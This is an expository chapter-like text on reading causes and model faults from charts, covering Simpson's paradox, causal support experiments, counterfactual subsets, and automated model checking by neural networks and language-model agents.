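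An analyst can reduce the first kind of miss by stating how sure she is and changing her mind when strong data contradict her. To reduce the second kind, she has to look at charts she doesn't need for testing her hypotheses. She can do that without making many more false discoveries if she records her planned comparisons beforehand and treats any other finding as tentative until she has checked it on new data.

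## Judging causes and confounding from charts

A pattern that reappears in new data is probably not due to chance, but it can still mislead an analyst about its cause. Confounding produces the same misleading association in every sample, and viewers can't see the confounding in a chart that leaves out the variable responsible.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with an infection and gives 100 of them a new drug. The table shows how many developed complications.

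| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All patients | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

The drug looks harmful in the totals and helpful in both groups, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors gave the drug mainly to severely ill patients, who would have had more complications anyway. Severity influences both the treatment and the outcome, so it is a confounder.

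An analyst can adjust for severity by calculating both risks for the same mix of patients. Half of the 200 cases are mild and half are severe, so

risk with the drug = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

risk without the drug = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

If severity is the only confounder, the drug appears to lower the risk by 10 percentage points. The sample is too small to be sure, since a standard test that combines the results from the two severity groups gives a p-value of about 0.2. In a test on the totals, however, the drug appears significantly harmful, with a p-value of 0.04. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, that p-value would be below one in a billion, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the drug is harmful.

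Splitting the data into groups can also mislead. Suppose doctors had assigned the drug at random, and the second row showed patients who had high blood pressure on the third day, which the drug can cause. The totals would then be the right comparison, because comparing patients within each row would leave out any harm the drug did by raising blood pressure. The counts could be the same in both cases.

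Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024), in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations*, give an example with social media use and happiness. The number of friends a person has at work might influence both, making it a confounder, or both might influence it, making it a collider. Comparing people with equal numbers of work friends helps in the first case, but in the second it can create an association between social media use and happiness even if they are unrelated. A viewer can't tell which case applies from the chart or a significance test without knowing or assuming how the data came about.

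### Causal support and the difference in proportions

The simplest way to judge a cause from counts is to compare proportions. Psychologists call the difference ΔP:

ΔP = P(effect | cause present) − P(effect | cause absent)

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, point out that ΔP measures the strength of a causal relationship, assuming one exists. People often want to know whether one exists at all, and a small ΔP doesn't settle that. Griffiths and Tenenbaum quote a ΔP of only about 0.00083 for smoking and lung cancer, even though the connection is well established.

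A rival measure, causal power, divides ΔP by the share of cases in which the cause could have made a difference. In an example from Griffiths and Tenenbaum, one chemical raises the number of mice expressing a gene from 30 of 60 to 36 of 60, and another raises the number expressing a different gene from 54 of 60 to 60 of 60. ΔP is 0.1 for both, but causal power is 0.2 for the first chemical and 1 for the second, which affected every mouse it could have. Like ΔP, causal power ignores sample size, so it would be the same with 600 mice in each group at the same proportions.

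Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore proposed causal support, which compares two explanations of the data, one with a causal link and one without:

causal support = log [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)] + log [P(link) / P(no link)]

The first term measures the evidence, and the second measures the prior odds. A causal support of 0 means the two explanations are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a value of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one in favour of the link.

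To calculate P(data | link), the analyst has to allow for not knowing how strong the link is. For a treatment that can only prevent a disease, let w₀ be the risk without treatment and w₁ the share of cases that the treatment prevents. The risk with treatment is then w₀ × (1 − w₁). The analyst calculates the probability of the observed counts for every combination of w₀ and w₁ between 0 and 1, and takes the average. Without a link, w₁ is fixed at 0 and only w₀ varies. With equal prior odds, the results for three small datasets are:

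| Ill without treatment | Ill with treatment | ΔP | Causal support | Probability of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 | −1.8 | 14% |

The first two datasets have the same ΔP, but only the larger one is good evidence that the treatment has an effect. The third is evidence against an effect, whereas a significance test would only fail to reject the null hypothesis.

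Causal support can account for confounding only if one of the explanations includes the confounder. For the totals in the hospital table, the corresponding calculation for a drug that can only do harm gives a causal support of about 0.7, or odds of two to one that the drug causes complications. With ten times as many patients, it gives about 19, which is near certainty. The calculation cannot account for severity because neither explanation includes it.

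In several earlier experiments, causal support predicted people's judgments better than ΔP or causal power. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum rescaled each model's predictions before measuring their correlation with the judgments. Someone whose log odds were always half of what they should be would still show a perfect correlation, so the result doesn't show whether people's judgments change by the right amount.

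### Two explanations and five displays

In the first experiment of *Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021), online workers played an analyst who had to decide whether a treatment protects against a disease. Each dataset recorded how many people had the treatment, the disease, and a gene known to cause the disease. Two small diagrams showed the possible explanations, one with an arrow for the treatment's effect and one without. Participants split 100 votes between the two explanations and were to assume that no other was possible.

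The researchers simulated data for samples of 100, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 people, with a treatment that prevented 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of cases. Each participant judged one dataset from each of the 16 combinations, plus two attention checks, using one of five displays:

- a text table of counts
- icon arrays, with one dot per person
- bar charts for each combination of treatment and gene
- bar charts that participants could merge or split by clicking on the table's headings
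- three linked bar charts, in which clicking on a bar, such as "treated", filtered the other two

Kale and colleagues converted the votes into log odds and fitted a straight line:

log odds of the votes = intercept + slope × causal support

The slope measures sensitivity to the evidence, and the intercept measures response bias. A perfect Bayesian agent would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. With a slope of 0.5, a person who saw the dataset with 60 and 40 cases out of 100 would give the treatment 80 votes instead of 94.

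Among the 408 people in the analysis, the average slope was far below 1 with every display, and no chart reliably beat the text table. The only reliable difference was that people who had the linked charts but never clicked on them had a slope of about zero. That was the correct response, because the charts showed nothing relevant until they were filtered. People who did click had slopes similar to those of the other groups. Those who merged and split bars seemed to do slightly worse than those who left the bars alone, but not reliably so. They had grouped the data by gene almost as often as by treatment, and in this task the gene was a distraction.

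Participants also leaned towards "no effect". When the evidence was neutral, they gave the treatment well under 50 votes with every display except the linked charts. The bias was largest with icon arrays, at up to 20 percentage points. The researchers had told participants that neither explanation was more likely beforehand, so they had little reason to favour "no effect" on the grounds that many experimental treatments fail. Such a prior also shouldn't depend on whether the counts appear as dots or as linked bars.

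People who saw icon arrays or ordinary bar charts responded less to the evidence when the sample was large, as one would expect if they doubted the law of large numbers. With most displays, people were also more sensitive to evidence against the treatment than to evidence for it. Jessica Hullman (2021), in *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?*, writes that the researchers had not expected this difference. She suggests that people may look for disconfirming evidence because it is the easiest way to test an explanation.

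### What 100 votes can express

Both patterns have a less interesting possible explanation, which is that the voting scale was too short. Evidence for a real effect grows quickly with sample size, while evidence against one grows slowly. From the settings of the experiment, the approximate causal support for a typical dataset is:

| People in the dataset | Treatment has no effect | Treatment prevents 40% of cases |
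|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.2 (22%) | 0.7 (67%) |
| 500 | −2.0 (12%) | 6 (99.8%) |
| 1,500 | −2.6 (7%) | 21 (over 99.9999%) |

A participant who gives the treatment 99 of 100 votes expresses log odds of 4.6. She cannot express log odds of 21 in whole votes, because the only higher vote, 100 to none, has no finite log odds. Someone who gave the exact Bayesian answer but never went above 99 would have a slope of 1 between the two datasets of 100 people and only about 0.3 between the two datasets of 1,500. She would seem to neglect large samples. She would also seem more sensitive to evidence against the treatment, because that evidence stays within the range of the scale.

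Participants earned a 25-cent bonus whenever their answer was within five percentage points of the benchmark, which gave them no reason to try harder. For the strongest datasets, 95 votes earned the bonus, although 95 votes amounts to log odds of only 2.9.

The voting scale can't fully explain the results, because many people failed even where a rough answer was enough. The attention checks were the two datasets with the strongest evidence for and against the treatment. Kale and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave less than half the votes to the right explanation on either check, but that would have removed 48% of the sample. They used only the easier check, which removed 26%, so about three in ten of the people they kept had failed the other one. The researchers could separate real insensitivity from the limits of the scale by repeating the analysis using only datasets where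 the Bayesian answer lies between, say, 5% and 95%. If the slopes stayed low and still fell with sample size, the original interpretation would be much more secure.

Hullman also has doubts about the votes because people may not hold their beliefs in a form that adds up to 100. Some of the gap between their answers and the benchmark may come from the difficulty of converting beliefs into votes. She also wonders how natural it is to consider a closed list of explanations. She is not sure how long she would have to think about why shark attacks rise with ice cream sales before she felt her list was complete.

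### How the benchmark averages over unknown strengths

One choice behind the benchmark is how to average likelihoods over the possible strengths of causes. Causal support requires averaging the likelihoods and then taking the logarithm of the average. In the text of their paper, Kale and colleagues instead describe averaging the log likelihoods. Their printed algorithm follows neither method, since it adds up 10,000 log likelihoods and subtracts the logarithm of 10,000. Kale's doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Mechanisms for Reasoning with Uncertainty Visualizations* (2022), reprints the algorithm unchanged.

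Averaging likelihoods before taking the logarithm can give a very different result from averaging the log likelihoods. Getting 70 heads in 100 tosses is good evidence against a fair coin, since the average likelihood for a coin of unknown rate is about 430 times the likelihood for a fair one. But the average log likelihood for the unknown rate is −100 whatever the tosses show, compared with −69 for the fair coin, so averaging the logarithms would always favour the fair coin.

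In the treatment experiment, averaging the logarithms would make the untreated people irrelevant, because both explanations assign them the same average. The benchmark would depend only on the treated people and would favour a treatment effect for nearly every dataset, including most of those without one. The printed sum has the same fault, since it only multiplies the difference by 10,000. But Kale and colleagues report adjusting their settings until the benchmark favoured an effect in half of the trials. The correct calculation favours an effect in roughly half of the 16 combinations, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the benchmark.

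The other choice is which treatment strengths to consider. The benchmark assumes that a treatment that works is equally likely to prevent any share of cases from 0% to 100%. For a typical dataset of 1,500 people in which the treatment prevents 10% of cases, the benchmark gives a probability of an effect of about 36%, because most of the strengths it includes fit the data badly. A Bayesian agent that expected working treatments to prevent at most 20% of cases would give about 73%. The question participants answered did not mention strength, so two people could read the chart perfectly, reason correctly, and disagree by nearly 40 votes.

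### Four explanations, none of them confounding

The second experiment was meant to test whether people can detect confounding. The treatment now always worked to some extent, and participants divided their votes among four explanations: the gene did nothing, it caused the disease, it stopped the treatment from working, or it did both. Kale and colleagues called the last of these confounding.

That is not what the word usually means. A confounder has to influence who gets the treatment, as severity did in the hospital. In this experiment, half of each sample received the treatment, and the gene had no influence on who was in that half. A factor that changes how well a treatment works is usually called an effect modifier. The expected rates of disease under the strongest settings show the difference:

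| | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gene | 4.0% | 20.0% | 16.0 |
| With the gene | 57.8% | 76.0% | 18.2 |
| Everyone | 25.5% | 42.4% | 16.9 |

The overall difference is the average of the differences for people with and without the gene, weighted by group size (40% have the gene). Someone could therefore get the treatment's average effect right without correcting for the gene or anything else. Simpson's paradox could arise only by chance in sampling.

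Viewers had a different difficulty, because the answer depends on how one measures the effect. The treatment prevents 80% of cases among people without the gene and only 24% among people with it, so in the researchers' model the gene clearly interferes with the treatment. But the treatment lowers the rate of cases by slightly more percentage points among people with the gene. A viewer who compares the gaps between bars, a natural way to read a bar chart, would conclude that the gene does not interfere.

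The signal that Kale and colleagues describe for this part of the task is also ambiguous. They compare disease rates between treated people with and without the gene, and take a difference near zero as evidence that the gene doesn't affect the treatment. But if the gene caused the disease and didn't affect the treatment, 15.2% of treated people with the gene would fall ill at the strongest setting, compared with 4% of those without it. A viewer must also consider the untreated rates to tell the two explanations apart.

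The results for the 519 people in the analysis resembled those of the first experiment. Slopes were closer to 0 than to 1, and no display was reliably better than text. People were again more sensitive with smaller samples, except with the linked charts, and when the data counted against an effect of the gene. The voting scale could again have produced both patterns. When all four explanations were equally likely, people gave the last one fewer than the correct 25 votes with every display except the text table. Kale and colleagues suggest that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum note that Bayesian methods for learning causal structure often give complex structures a lower prior too, so the preference is an error only because the task called for equal priors.

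Kale and colleagues asked 519 participants how they had used the charts, and 235 gave uninformative answers. Among the other 284 participants, 222 (78%) described an adequate way to judge the gene's effect on the disease, 168 (59%) described one for its effect on the treatment, and 81 (29%) mentioned sample size. The researchers conclude that many people understood the task but had trouble getting the answer from the charts. This is plausible for the effect on the disease, but participants needed both strategies to judge the explanation with both effects, and at most 168 of the 519 are known to have had them.

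Participants were online workers with no training in the task, and Hullman wants to see the study repeated with analysts. A repeat could also include real confounding. The researchers would make people with the gene more likely to receive the treatment, so that the totals led to the wrong answer, and ask participants whether the treatment works. Participants who relied on the totals would be wrong at any sample size, so a chart could help them only by getting them to look separately at people with and without the gene.

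Such an experiment would be a harder test of the linked charts than either of these two. Kale and colleagues compare filtering to computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do operator", which describes what would happen if someone imposed a treatment on everybody. Filtering gives the same answer only when nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome. In the hospital data, clicking on "drug" would show a complication rate of 42%, but giving the drug to all 200 patients would lead to a rate of about 30%.

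### Charts and topics that invite causal readings

People also draw causal conclusions when nobody offers them a list of explanations. In 2019, Xiong and colleagues showed people correlated data in several kinds of chart and found that people read causes into all of the charts. Borland and colleagues recount that the tendency was stronger when the chart aggregated the data more. Bar charts seemed more causal than scatterplots, but when the researchers varied only the marks within a type of chart, lines and dots seemed more causal than bars, so the bars themselves are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between chart types. Two bars for the hospital's totals show a difference of 14 points but hide the individual patients, and seeing some of those patients might have prompted a viewer to ask why the groups differ.

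Causal judgments depend on the topic as well as the chart. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, first measured what people believe before they see any data. They collected 56 pairs of variables, 50 of them from popular public datasets. Five came from a collection of spurious correlations, such as the divorce rate in Maine and the consumption of margarine, and the last pair was "Variable A" and "Variable B". Ninety-two online workers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much an increase in the first variable would cause an increase in the second. Average ratings varied widely between pairs.

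In a second study, people gave the same kind of rating after seeing a scatterplot, line chart or bar chart with one of five levels of association, from 0 to 1. Their ratings depended on both the association in the chart and the causal prior for that pair. The priors could raise or lower ratings, and also affected people's confidence.

Wang and colleagues describe these as over- and underestimates, but a viewer should use what she knows about the subject. A strong correlation between studying and grades is better evidence of a cause than an equally strong one between margarine and divorce, because only the first has a plausible mechanism. In the formula for causal support, this knowledge belongs in the prior odds. A viewer would be wrong to count it twice by also seeing a stronger association than the chart shows, as people sometimes do when they estimate correlations. A single rating of causal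 strength can't separate these two effects, so an experimenter would have to ask about the association and the cause separately.

Neither study had a correct answer to score people against, so it is unclear whether a chart that leads to fewer causal readings improves viewers' sensitivity or only changes their response bias. To distinguish the two, researchers would need some datasets generated by a process in which the cause is real and others in which a confounder produces the association.

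### Showing a comparable group

Borland, Gotz and others have tried to build the missing comparison into the chart. Most analysis software lets a user filter the data and compare the selected records with the rest. Their prototype, CoFact, adds a third group. When a user filters house sales by floor area, for example, the software divides the data into three subsets:

- the included subset, which contains the houses that match the filter
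- the excluded subset, which contains the houses that don't
- the counterfactual subset, which contains those excluded houses that most resemble the included ones in other respects

The user then compares sale prices across the subsets. If the included houses sold for more than the excluded ones but not more than the counterfactual ones, floor area probably doesn't explain the difference.

The method would work well on the hospital data. Of the 100 patients who got the drug, 80 were severe cases. The software could match that mix by taking all 20 severe cases and five of the mild ones from the untreated patients. At the rates in the table, 12 of the severe cases and one of the mild ones would have complications, or 13 of 25 (52%). The chart would show complication rates of 42% with the drug and 52% for comparable patients without it, so the drug would no longer look harmful.

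In a study by Kaul and colleagues, users of ordinary bar and line charts tended to read the variable they had filtered on as a cause. Seeing counterfactual subsets partly reduced this tendency when the data did not support a causal link. Wang and colleagues mention a later study in which static charts with counterfactual subsets also helped. As with chart types, a fall in causal readings could reflect only a change in response bias.

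Borland and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets can only be similar and that many relevant factors are not in the data. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the software could not have used it to select severe cases. Matching on the wrong variable could also bias the comparison. Matching patients on blood pressure after treatment would hide part of the drug's effect, and matching people on a collider could create an association where none exists. The software needs a causal diagram, or a user who knows the subject, to determine which variables to match on.

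Matching also leaves fewer people to compare. The comparison group in the hospital example has only 25 patients, so its rate of 52% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the drug's apparent benefit. A viewer who has avoided the confounding must still notice how small the group is, and only 29% of those who described a strategy to Kale and colleagues mentioned sample size.

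## Automating the checks that people make with graphs

CoFact picks a comparison group but leaves the conclusion to the user. As a thought experiment, Hullman and Gelman also asked how an artificial intelligence could do statistics without a user. Anyone who tries to program an analysis has to spell out what human analysts do at each step, and may find ways to improve the software that people use.

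### An AI statistician in three steps

Hullman and Gelman divide a Bayesian analysis into three steps:

1. Set up a probability model that fits what is known about the subject and about how the data were collected.
2. Calculate the posterior, given the data.
3. Evaluate the model, by asking whether it fits the data, whether its conclusions make sense, and how much they depend on its assumptions. If something is wrong, change the model and start again.

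For the sleep histogram, an analyst might choose a normal distribution in step 1, estimate its mean and standard deviation in step 2, and notice in step 3 that too few users sleep more than 9.5 hours.

In 2021, all three steps still needed people. Step 2 needed them least, because software could already do most of the calculation and monitor whether a simulation had converged. Step 1 took some creativity, but Hullman and Gelman could imagine a program that built models from standard parts. They called step 3 "likely the toughest part to automate". Analysts often discover a misfit through open-ended exploration, when they see an unexpected pattern or a result that conflicts with what they know about the subject.

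Automated machine learning usually reduces step 3 to a single number, such as the prediction error on data not used to fit the model. Hullman and Gelman suggested a module closer to human checking, which would make many kinds of predictions from the fitted model and compare them with a database of facts about the subject, but they were unsure how to build it from existing techniques. In effect, they forecast which step would take longest to automate, and later systems allow a partial check of that forecast.

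### A trained reader of residual plots

Lineups need many viewers, so they are hard to use routinely. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to replace the viewers for one common check, the plot of residuals against fitted values.

The network had to learn from plots whose defects were known, so the researchers simulated 80,000 plots for training and 8,000 for testing. The regressions had one or two predictors and 50 to 500 observations. Some left out a curve, some had unequal variance or non-normal errors, and some combined these defects. For each plot, the researchers calculated how far the residuals' true distribution was from the one a correct regression would produce:

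D = ln(1 + K)

Here K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the same group had used as the effect size in its experiment with human viewers. The group spread the training plots evenly over values of D from 0 to 7, so that faint defects were as common as obvious ones.

The network's inputs are a 32 × 32 pixel image of each plot, the number of observations, and four numerical summaries of the pattern of points. Larger images gave slightly worse results. The network estimates D, and its estimates for the test plots were off by about 0.43 on average.

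The estimates were least accurate for plots without any defect. The true D of these plots is 0, but the typical error was about 1.3, because random scatter often forms some kind of shape. The researchers therefore compare each estimate with the estimates for null plots simulated from the fitted regression:

p = (1 + number of null plots that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null plots)

In an example from *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a straight line predicts cars' stopping distances from their speeds. The network gave the residual plot a score of 3.16 and the 100 null plots an average score of 1.27. The p-value was 0.0396, or 4/101, so three null plots must have scored at least as high as the real one. The procedure is in effect a lineup of 101 plots with the network as the only viewer, so a less accurate network would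 reduce only the test's power. Users can extend the software to other kinds of regression by changing how it simulates the null plots.

To compare the network with people, the researchers applied it to 1,116 lineups from the earlier experiment. They counted a lineup as a rejection when the real plot had the highest score of the 20 plots.

| Defect | Lineups | Network agreed with the formal test | Network agreed with viewers |
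|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal variance | 540 | 86% | 68% |
| Non-linearity | 576 | 80% | 67% |

The network was less sensitive than the formal tests but more sensitive than the viewers. All three agreed on about half of the lineups, which implies that viewers agreed with the tests even less often than with the network. The network was probably closer to the tests because the researchers had trained it on a calculated distance, not on human answers. They had considered using human answers, but these were too few and varied in quality between studies.

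The network can respond to patterns that standard tests for regression defects miss. In one example, the residuals formed the outline of a dinosaur. The RESET and Breusch-Pagan tests both gave p-values above 0.3, but the network rejected the regression. The Shapiro-Wilk test rejected it too, so an analyst who ran all three tests would have known that something was wrong but not what the problem was.

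In another example, a correct regression produced a triangular residual plot because its predictor was skewed. The Breusch-Pagan test rejected the regression with a p-value of 0.046. The network did not reject it, because the null plots had the same triangular shape. This is weak evidence against the Breusch-Pagan test, which is expected to reject about 5% of correct regressions.

Li and colleagues also propose an index that corrects for sample size, since the same defect is easier to see with more points:

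index = 10 + D − ln(n)

They call a defect strong if the index is above 8 and weak if it is below 6. These labels do not work for small samples. With 50 observations, ln(n) is 3.9, so a plot with an estimated D of 0 still has an index of 6.1, which counts as a moderate defect. The p-value from the null plots doesn't have this problem.

### Language models as critics

The neural network handles one kind of plot, whereas a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code, can devise checks for many kinds of statistical model. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes Box's Apprentice, an early system that uses language models in this way. A language model writes a statistical model as code, software fits it, a language model criticises the fit and suggests changes, and the cycle repeats.

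The language model may invent faults, however. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, dealt with this by requiring every criticism to pass a significance test. They demonstrated their system on simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes. Radon levels depended on the local uranium level and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. The starting model left out the floor, and the dataset also contained two irrelevant variables, county and soil. One cycle works as follows:

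1. The language model receives a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model, but not the data.
2. It writes a set of test statistics as short programs. One might compare radon levels in basements with those on first floors.
3. Software simulates many datasets from the fitted model and calculates each statistic for all of them.
4. It calculates the same statistics for the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.
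5. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of statistics and discards those that are not significant.
6. The language model describes each remaining discrepancy in words, and a language model uses this description to revise the code. Software then fits the new model.

Steps 3 and 4 are an ordinary posterior predictive check, except that a language model chose what to compare. Of 20 criticisms of the radon model, five were significant. Four correctly pointed to the floor variable, and the fifth was that the model got the range of radon levels wrong, but it didn't identify the cause. When a language model criticised the radon model without any tests, it gave generic advice, and the revisions often added every available variable.

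In most of the other experiments, the language model proposed 24 statistics, so at an overall threshold of 0.05 each p-value had to be below about 0.002. The researchers measured the false positive rate on simulated data, with 20 datasets for each of six pairings of data and model, and it stayed close to the chosen threshold. If half of the pairings used a correct model, the rate comes from 60 datasets. A rate of 5% would then have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so this is only a rough confirmation.

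The published p-value formula is also one-sided, so it detects only statistics that are too large in the real data. The upper tail of the sleep histogram contains too few users, so the p-value for that count would be close to 1 and the system would discard a correct criticism. A two-sided p-value would fix this.

On real datasets with models written by experts, revisions based on CriticAL's criticisms improved the predictive score by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. This figure overstates how often a typical revision helps, because the researchers reported the best of several revisions for each dataset. They also tried a critic that saw only the statistical model's code and ran no tests. CriticAL beat it by the same margin in 53% of cases and lost to it in 29%. These percentages match nine wins and five losses on 17 datasets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.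 Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the language model's general knowledge of statistics.

CriticAL also never gives its language model the data or the predictions. The language model gave poor advice on a dataset about mesquite bushes, for which the statistical model could predict negative values although the data contained none. A person who plotted the predictions beside the data would probably have noticed this mismatch.

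### Checking the forecast

By 2026, software could automate much of step 3. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on 200 Bayesian programs that ran without errors but were wrong for their data. One type of fault was a normal distribution fitted to data with many extreme values. The checks compared the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros in the real data with those in replicated data, and tested for signs that the fitting had gone wrong.

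These checks flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 2% of the correct ones. Detection rose to 78% when the software also compared each program's predictions with those of a small library of standard models. Ordinary software tests, which only confirm that a program runs and produces output of the right form, detected none of the faults.

Xu and colleagues then asked language models to repair faults that nobody could have found by reading the code alone. GPT-5.1 fixed 33% when told only that the model might be wrong, and 92% when given the check results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 75% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 12 attempts, but the benefit also held in a combined analysis of 15 language models. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its program had passed the software tests reduced its success rate to 25%, presumably because it treated the program as correct.

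Step 1 was not fully automated either. When language models wrote statistical models from scratch, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were wrong for their data. Hullman and Gelman were right that software could build models from parts, but something still has to check the result.

*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) automated all three steps without plots or a separate critic. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) wrote and fitted a statistical model. It then received a score for the model's predictions on held-out data and any warnings from the fitting software, and decided whether to keep its latest change.

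In one test, the data followed a wave with uneven noise, and about 6% of the points were extreme outliers. The agent started with a straight line, and within 11 revisions it had found the wave, the uneven noise and roughly the right share of outliers. Its score fell from 2.16 to 1.23 (lower is better), close to the 1.14 that someone who knew the true process would get. Hullman and Gelman had contrasted this kind of scoring with human model checking, but here the agent used it to find much the same things that a person might find in a plot.

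The agent never saw the held-out data, but it tried many changes against the same score. In another test, the true relationship was a straight line, but the agent added a bend because it improved the score. This is the multiple comparisons problem again. Checking the final model on new data would help expose such mistakes.

The forecast has therefore held only in part. Software can now find many faults that someone has listed in advance. The four summaries that Xu and colleagues used might reveal the short upper tail of the sleep histogram, since the longest sleep would be shorter than the model predicts. They would probably not reveal the excess of users who sleep between eight and nine hours, which a person could see without planning to look for it.

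### Looking at a plot and computing on the data

An AI system can look at a plot as an image or calculate from the numbers behind it. It may also draw a plot without looking at it. In *Your AI can't see gorillas* (February 2025), Gohel gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the dataset with the hidden gorilla and asked what they noticed. Both drew a scatterplot of steps against body mass index, then reported averages and general trends without mentioning the gorilla.

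When Gohel uploaded an image of the plot, GPT-4o said that the points seemed to form an artistic pattern, and Claude described artificial-looking curves and gaps. Neither recognised a gorilla, and both had earlier failed to look at the plot. Gohel held only one conversation with each system, and much stronger systems have since replaced them.

*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), another early evaluation, reports that eight vision-language models did worse than people on six tests of graph reading. The models did not necessarily get wrong the questions that people found difficult, so they differed from people in more than overall skill.

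Images could still help a system that already had the data. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, found that GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 described simulated datasets more accurately when given a scatterplot along with the numbers. The plot added no information, so it must have made some patterns easier to find. The researchers used a blank chart and a chart of different data for comparison.

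For some tasks, calculation is clearly better. The vision model in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* compares correlations using only summary statistics of the images, so it makes mistakes that a program with the data would avoid by calculating r. Those mistakes help a researcher who wants to imitate human vision, but not an analyst who wants the correlation.

Language models can also misread a plot when it contradicts their expectations. Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models were right 85% to 100% of the time when the plotted variables had neutral names. Altman and Couch then secretly reversed the relationship between size and price in a well-known dataset about diamonds. None of the models ever reported that larger diamonds cost less.

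Altman and Couch tested whether the systems had misread the plot by asking a second copy of each one to describe only the visual pattern. The second copy's descriptions were fairly accurate, but the first copy usually doubted or ignored them. The main problem was therefore that the systems gave too much weight to their prior beliefs. A strong prior about diamond prices is reasonable, but it should not change how a system describes the plot.

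This weakness shrank quickly. Couch (2026) reported in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that by June 2026 newer systems were close to the maximum score on the test. Posit (2026), a company that makes data analysis software, then released a harder test, in which an agent works through an ordinary analysis and has to plot data with a subtle fault. In one example, some patients' cholesterol values lie exactly on a line because somebody filled in missing measurements. The agent gets full credit for mentioning the fault unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when asked what it sees.

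The best systems, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. They usually noticed more pronounced versions of the faults, which suggests that they could not see the subtle ones. Agents sometimes added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the fault. The line may have hidden the fault, but Posit did not assign the lines at random, so agents may also have added them to plots whose faults were harder to see.

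The 16% score is hard to compare with human performance because Posit gives no scores for people. Posit also gives no false alarm rate for plots without a fault, so the score does not separate sensitivity from response bias. An agent that warned about every plot might score higher but be less useful.

Newer evidence also points to vision as a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) gave leading systems elementary questions and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. More reasoning time helped considerably with text and symbols but little with images. The questions were not specifically about statistical graphs, so the 73% does not measure how often systems misread them.

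An agent can make up for weak vision by calculating. In the cholesterol example, it could measure each point's distance from the line and count how many distances are exactly zero. This would find the fault even if the plot were too crowded for anyone to see it. But the agent would first have to think of the check, whereas an analyst with good eyesight might notice the points without suspecting a fault. Hullman and Gelman expected this unprompted noticing to be the difficult part of step 3, and Posit's results suggest that it was still difficult in mid-2026.

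A lineup experiment could separate the two abilities. Researchers would give one group of agents the plots as images, another the underlying numbers, and a third both. Half of the lineups would contain no real difference, and people would judge the same plots. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues gave whole lineups to a neural network, which performed poorly, partly because so many plots require a large image. General-purpose systems accept larger images, so they might do better. If the agents with only the numbers matched people on unfamiliar patterns, weak vision would matter much less for automated analysis.
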